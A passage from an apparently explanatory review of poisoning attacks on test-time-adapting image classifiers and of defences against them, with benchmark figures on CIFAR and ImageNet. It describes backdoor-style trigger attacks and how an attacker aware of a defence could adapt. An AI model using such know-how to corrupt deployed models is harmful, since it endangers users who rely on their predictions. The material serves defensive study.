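CoTTA was again hard to damage, but ROID was not, so ROID's good results against Su and colleagues' attacks don't show that it is robust in general. The 18-point increase on CIFAR-100-C must include errors in many classes besides the victim class, because one class out of 100 can add at most one point to the average. On ImageNet-C the increases were smaller, from almost nothing for EATA to about 7 points for PeTTA, another continual method.

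The 2026 attack by Nguyen and Nguyen resembles a backdoor because it targets only images with a trigger. In the tests, the trigger was either a small patch or a wave-like pattern over the whole image, and it appeared in 5% of the images. The attacker did not know the adaptation method and could change each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

On ImageNet-C, classifiers adapted with TENT and RPL gave the attacker's label to between 92% and 97% of the triggered images. Without the attack, the figure was about 0.1% or less, so the trigger alone had almost no effect. The attack's success rates were 79–93% on CIFAR-10-C and 67–92% on CIFAR-100-C.

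This answers part of Su and colleagues' objection, because an attacker no longer needs to see the victim's image to achieve success rates close to those of Wu and colleagues. But the image must carry the trigger, so it is not an entirely ordinary input, and the poisoned images must still be in the same batch.

Keeping the attack hidden could make it much less successful. On CIFAR-10-C with the wave-like trigger, optimising for attack success alone gave an average success rate of 87.4% over five adaptation methods. Adding the goal of leaving other predictions unchanged cut this to 37.7% when neither goal had priority. When Nguyen and Nguyen gave attack success priority, the rate rose to 91.0%, and the overall mix of predicted labels stayed close to normal.

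The main experiments in all five studies used convolutional image classifiers on research benchmarks, so their figures do not transfer directly to adapted CLIP-type models or to a commercial service. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) uses the term "test-time poisoning" in a different sense, for attacks on reasoning language models through manipulated prompts, worked examples or system instructions. These attacks leave the weights unchanged, so they do not show how easily someone could poison a language model that updates its weights in use.

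## Defences and what they cost

A defence can protect the normalisation statistics or the learned parameters, remove whatever makes an image harmful before the model processes it, or prevent one user's images from affecting another user's predictions. Attacks will presumably be rare, so the main drawback of a defence for an operator is lower accuracy on benign images.

Defences also tend to look better when the attacker doesn't know about them. In a 2023 experiment, Wu and colleagues raised TENT's learning rate fivefold. This reduced the success rate of their targeted attack from 75.7% to 52.0% when five images in a batch of 200 from ImageNet-C were malicious. TENT probably wasn't any safer, because the attacker had ignored the gradient step when crafting the images, and the higher learning rate made that step too large to ignore. With 20 malicious images, the attack still succeeded every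 time, and the change lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

### Blending in the source statistics

An attacker can't alter the source statistics, because the developers computed them before deployment. Wu and colleagues therefore blend them with the test-batch statistics, as Schneider and colleagues did for small batches, but with a fixed weight τ:

μ = τ · μₛ + (1 − τ) · μₜ

μₛ is the source mean and μₜ is the batch mean, and the variances are weighted the same way. When τ = 1, the formula uses only source statistics. The paper's text describes the reverse, but its results fit the formula, since raising τ generally lowered both the attack's success and the accuracy on corrupted images. On ImageNet-C, accuracy began to fall only when τ exceeded 0.6.

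The earlier batch of 200, with ten malicious activations of 10, had a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 5.70, so normalisation reduced a benign activation of 1.0 to 0.21. If the source mean is 0 and the source variance is 1, blending with τ = 0.6 gives a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 2.88, and the benign activation becomes 0.47. The example assumes that the source statistics suit the test images, in which case the model did not need to adapt.

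The earlier foggy sign example shows the drawback. The new statistics gave a sharp edge a value of 2, while the frozen layer gave it −0.25. With τ = 0.6, the value is 0.30, so the edge survives but loses most of its strength.

Wu and colleagues also found that their attack distorted the statistics mainly in the later layers, so they tried using only source statistics there. With τ = 0.6 and 20 malicious images, doing this in the last eight normalisation layers cut the attack's success rate by about 40 points. Extending it to the last 16 layers lowered accuracy by about 2 points. This small drop makes sense, because new statistics also do the most harm in the later layers when the class proportions change.

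The best combination of the two measures cut the attack's success rate on an ordinary ResNet-50 by about 50 percentage points, with almost no loss of accuracy. But an attacker who could submit more images would probably still succeed.

### A median instead of a mean

*MedBN*, the 2024 method by Park and colleagues, replaces the mean of each channel with the median η over all images and locations in the batch. It then measures the spread around that median:

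ρ² = mean of (z − η)²

The layer subtracts η and divides by ρ. A short theorem justifies using the median instead of the mean. Suppose the benign values have mean M, and an attacker sets m of the n values to M + L. The overall mean becomes M + mL/n, which the attacker can make arbitrarily large by increasing L, even when m = 1. The median, however, stays between the smallest and largest benign values as long as fewer than half of the values are malicious.

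That limit can still be loose. If the benign values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and all the malicious values lie above them, the median of 200 values moves to 0.07 with 10 malicious values, 0.32 with 40 and 0.97 with 80.

The theorem also covers only the centre, not the spread. In the batch with ten activations of 10, the centre moves to 0.07 instead of 0.5. But ρ² is still a mean of squares, and it comes to 5.70 + (0.5 − 0.07)² = 5.88, so ρ is 2.43. A benign 1.0 becomes 0.93/2.43 = 0.38, compared with 0.21 under an ordinary mean, and a benign −1.0 becomes −0.44. The two end up 0.82 apart instead of 2, almost the same as the 0.84 under an ordinary mean. A single malicious value can still raise ρ without limit, which would shrink every benign activation towards zero.

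Even so, the method worked well in tests. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, without gradient updates. The attacks used 20 malicious images in a batch of 200.

| Statistics | Error without attack | Targeted attack's success | Error under indiscriminate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test batch | 66.6% | 97.8% | 81.5% |
| Wu and colleagues' blend | 66.6% | 32.2% | 77.3% |
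| Running average | 68.4% | 11.0% | 73.2% |
| Median | 69.6% | 0.4% | 69.7% |
| Median, with a median-based spread | 85.1% | 0.3% | 85.0% |

The running average starts from the source statistics and gives each new batch 20% of the weight. It did not reduce accuracy on the two CIFAR benchmarks.

The arithmetic above suggests why the median works against targeted attacks. Moving the mean shifts every benign activation in a direction the attacker chooses, and the attacker can combine these shifts across channels to favour a particular class. Inflating the spread only weakens the signal, which should raise the overall error more easily than it produces a chosen label. On CIFAR-10-C, an indiscriminate attack with 40 malicious images still raised the error from 15.2% to 22.3% with the median in place.

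The last row of the table shows why Park and colleagues rejected a median-based spread, which replaces ρ with the median distance from η. It gave the strongest protection against targeted attacks, but its error was 85.1%, compared with 82% for the same network without adaptation. This is possibly because a channel can respond strongly to a few objects and weakly elsewhere. The median distance ignores those few strong values, so the layer divides by a number that is much too small.

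### The price for TENT

Park and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as negligible, but their main tables show it only for methods without gradient updates. The loss can be much larger for TENT.

| Benchmark | Statistics | Error without attack | Targeted attack's success | Error under indiscriminate attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Mean | 13.7% | 72.4% | 28.1% |
| | Median | 14.1% | 18.4% | 20.3% |
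| CIFAR-100-C | Mean | 37.7% | 79.3% | 55.1% |
| | Median | 39.7% | 4.2% | 47.0% |
| ImageNet-C | Mean | 61.1% | 91.5% | 72.8% |
| | Median | 68.4% | 0.4% | 68.0% |

On ImageNet-C, the median raises TENT's error rate by 7.3 points when nobody attacks and lowers it by 4.8 points under an indiscriminate attack. It therefore lowers the average error only if more than 60% of batches contain such an attack. On CIFAR-10-C, it raises the error rate by 0.4 points without an attack and lowers it by 7.8 points under one, so it lowers the average error once about 5% of batches are attacked. An operator who fears one misread stop sign more than a slightly higher error rate might use the median even on ImageNet-C.

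The median also limits damage that builds up over time. When the attacker poisoned every batch of CIFAR-10-C, TENT's error averaged 31.4% with the mean and 20.8% with the median. (The paper prints 35.7% and 25.8%, but these don't match its own figures for the 15 corruptions.)

Small batches weaken the protection. When the classifier used test-batch statistics on CIFAR-100-C and about a fifth of the images were malicious, the targeted attack succeeded 2.8% of the time in batches of 200 and 12.7% of the time in batches of 16.

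The attacker in these tests knew about the median and used it in the calculations, which is fair in principle. But the gradient of a median passes only through the middle value, so gradient descent gives the attacker little guidance on how to move it. Park and colleagues also tried an attack that kept the median of the malicious images close to that of the benign ones. It succeeded 7.5% of the time against TENT with the median, but this is weak evidence for the defence because it succeeded only 31.9% of the time against unprotected TENT, compared with 72.4% for the ordinary attack. A harder test would target the spread, which the theorem doesn't cover.

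### Protecting the learned parameters

Better statistics don't stop a poisoned image from contributing to the gradient. In 2024 Su and colleagues started from plain entropy minimisation and added four measures that existing methods already use, mostly to prevent collapse:

- an entropy threshold of 0.05 × ln C, for C classes, above which images don't contribute
- augmentation, which trains the model to give an image and its altered copies the same prediction
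- averaged weights, with a slowly changing teacher like CoTTA's
- random restoration of source weights, also as in CoTTA, at a rate of 1% per step

The table gives the error on benign CIFAR-10-C images when half of the stream is poisoned, with one column for each of the two attacks described earlier. For comparison, the frozen model's error is 43.8%, and TENT's error without an attack is 19.7%.

| Measures added | Confident mistakes | Spread-out mistakes |
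|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Random restoration | 29.7% | 50.7% |
| Threshold | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| Threshold and augmentation | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| Threshold, augmentation and averaged weights | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| All four | 20.4% | 20.3% |

The threshold halves the damage from spread-out mistakes, but the model still does worse than the frozen one under confident mistakes, which Su and colleagues designed to get past such filters. After the threshold, augmentation makes the largest difference. They suggest this is because altering a poisoned image tends to move it away from the harmful direction the attacker chose. Random restoration adds nothing once augmentation and averaged weights are in place.

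The ablation covers only attacked streams, so it doesn't show how these combinations affect accuracy without an attack. CoTTA, which uses every measure except the threshold, had an error of only 16.5% on the benign stream, so those measures may not reduce accuracy on this benchmark. They do require more computation, because the system has to process altered copies and run a second model. The threshold is also very strict, at 0.115 for ten classes compared with 0.92 for EATA's usual setting. It admits only predictions with about 98% confidence or higher, so few useful images may pass in thick fog.

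Filtering images out of the gradient update also leaves the normalisation statistics open to attack. Park and colleagues found that malicious images clustered at low entropy, where filters let them through. On ImageNet-C, their targeted attack succeeded 94.5% of the time against EATA's filter without EATA's penalty, and 91.5% against TENT. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the same filter cut the attack's success rate from 75.7% to 41.3% with five malicious images, but only from 100% to 99.5% with 20. SAR's search for flat regions of the loss didn't help either. An attacker who poisoned every batch of ImageNet-C succeeded against SAR 96.9% of the time.

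In Su and colleagues' ablation, the attacker imitated the deployed model's answers but didn't plan for augmentation or averaging. An attacker who knew about augmentation could craft images that stay harmful after random alterations, and one who knew about averaging could spread the poison over a longer period. Augmentation can even help an attacker, as it did in Hoang and colleagues' simulation.

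### Cleaning the inputs

Another defence is to filter every image before it reaches the model, to try to erase the attacker's alterations. In 2023 Cong and colleagues tried three such filters on online TTT, using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and images with severe fog. They filtered benign images too, because the system can't distinguish them from poisoned ones.

1. Bit-depth reduction stores each colour value with 4 or 2 bits instead of 8.
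2. Random resizing and padding enlarges the 32-pixel image to a random size of up to 40 pixels and adds a black border.
3. JPEG compression discards fine detail, at quality settings of 90, 50 and 10 out of 100.

None of them stopped 100 poisoned images from degrading the model, and stronger compression lowered accuracy by itself.

Rounding colour values to 4 bits can't remove the attacker's change, because the available values are 17 apart on the 0 to 255 scale and the attacker could change each value by up to 32, or nearly two steps. At 2 bits the steps are 85 apart, but a change of 32 still moves more than a third of values to a different step, and the picture loses most of its shading.

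Resizing was also unlikely to stop the attack, because Cong and colleagues had randomly resized the images while crafting the poison, to make it work on models they couldn't see. The other two filters failed even though the crafting process did not account for them.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training trains a network on images altered to cause mistakes. For TTT, Cong and colleagues altered each training image to raise the rotation loss, then trained both heads on the original and the altered copy. This was the only one of their four defences that worked. With it, 100 poisoned images no longer reduced the model's accuracy.

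However, adversarial training lowered accuracy from the start, and each pass over the training data took about 13 times as long because the system had to keep crafting new altered images. The researchers consider this unrealistic for larger models. The defence also faced an easy test, because the training crafted images by the same method as the attack and the attacker worked from an ordinary substitute model. An attacker who expected the defence could have trained the substitute adversarially too.

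Wu and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks against an attacker who knew the networks' exact weights. They used ResNet-50 models that other researchers had already trained, so the operator would not need to do the extra training. With eight malicious images in a batch of 200 from ImageNet-C, the attack's success rate was about 80 percentage points lower than against an ordinary network. With 32 malicious images, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. When they also blended in the source statistics, with τ = 0.6, the success rate with 20 malicious images was about 20%.

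The two experiments test attacks through different channels, because the TTT network has no shared statistics. The second therefore doesn't refute the first, but it suggests that adversarial training raises the number of malicious images an attacker needs without making the attack impossible.

Adversarial training can reduce accuracy, depending on the dataset and on whether the network is adapted. Without adaptation, the adversarially trained networks were about 10 points less accurate than an ordinary one on ImageNet-C, but with new normalisation statistics they did about as well. On CIFAR-100-C they remained behind. They were also less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, classifying between 84.6% and 88.3% correctly, compared with 94.8% for a standard wide ResNet. TENT raised the best of them to 92.8%. This recovers most of the loss, but the system then depends on adaptation even for clean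 images.

### Resets

Restoring the source model undoes every change an attacker has made to the parameters. Scanning the model before deployment cannot replace this, because attacks like the one by Nguyen and Nguyen start from a clean model.

A reset schedule chosen for accuracy is too infrequent to protect against attacks. RDumb resets the model every 64,000 images, far more than the attacks on online TTT and TENT needed, and resetting much more often would lose most of the benefit of adapting.

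Resetting DUA can even help the attacker, because it brings back the large early update steps. An attacker who knew when resets happened would submit poisoned inputs straight afterwards.

Adapting to each image separately and then resetting the model, as standard TTT does, protects other users however sophisticated the attack is. Wu and colleagues say such methods usually perform worse than those that use batches. The better ones, such as Gandelsman and colleagues' masked autoencoder, are slow.

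### Private copies

Giving each user private parameters and separate batches keeps one user's uploads from affecting another user's copy of the model. Each copy then sees fewer images, which is a bigger drawback for methods that learn slowly. DUA learns from a handful of images, so it would lose little. TENT needs full batches and many steps, so an occasional user might never get much benefit from it.

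Giving each client a private copy of the model doesn't guarantee clean inputs, and *FedPoisonTTP* presents an attack on such personalised models. An operator can avoid outsiders' images by adapting only on images from a trusted source. For example, a carmaker could drive its own test car into fog, re-estimate the model's normalisation statistics from a few dozen frames, and send the frozen model to its customers. It would then give up the main attraction of test-time adaptation, that the first car to meet new conditions can adjust by itself.

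### Not adapting

Freezing the model prevents test-time poisoning altogether. Compared with adapting, it loses no accuracy in clear conditions but a great deal under heavy corruption. At the error rates Su and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10-C, TENT would still make fewer errors on average than the frozen model if the worst attack were under way less than about 44% of the time. However, average error is the wrong measure where a single targeted mistake could kill somebody.

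A system could adapt only after it detects a shift. This shortens the time it is exposed, but an attacker might trigger the detector with artificial fog.

A frozen model loses less accuracy on corrupted images if it was trained on distorted ones. In Rusak and colleagues' results on ImageNet-C, a frozen ResNet-50 trained on heavily distorted images had a mean corruption error only 2 points higher than an ordinary ResNet-50 adapted by entropy minimisation. Adapting the specially trained model would still lower its error by 11 points, but the training doesn't make adaptation safe. With ten malicious images in a batch of 200, Wu and colleagues' targeted attack on TENT succeeded about 95% of the time against networks trained with distorted images, almost as often as against an ordinary ResNet-50.
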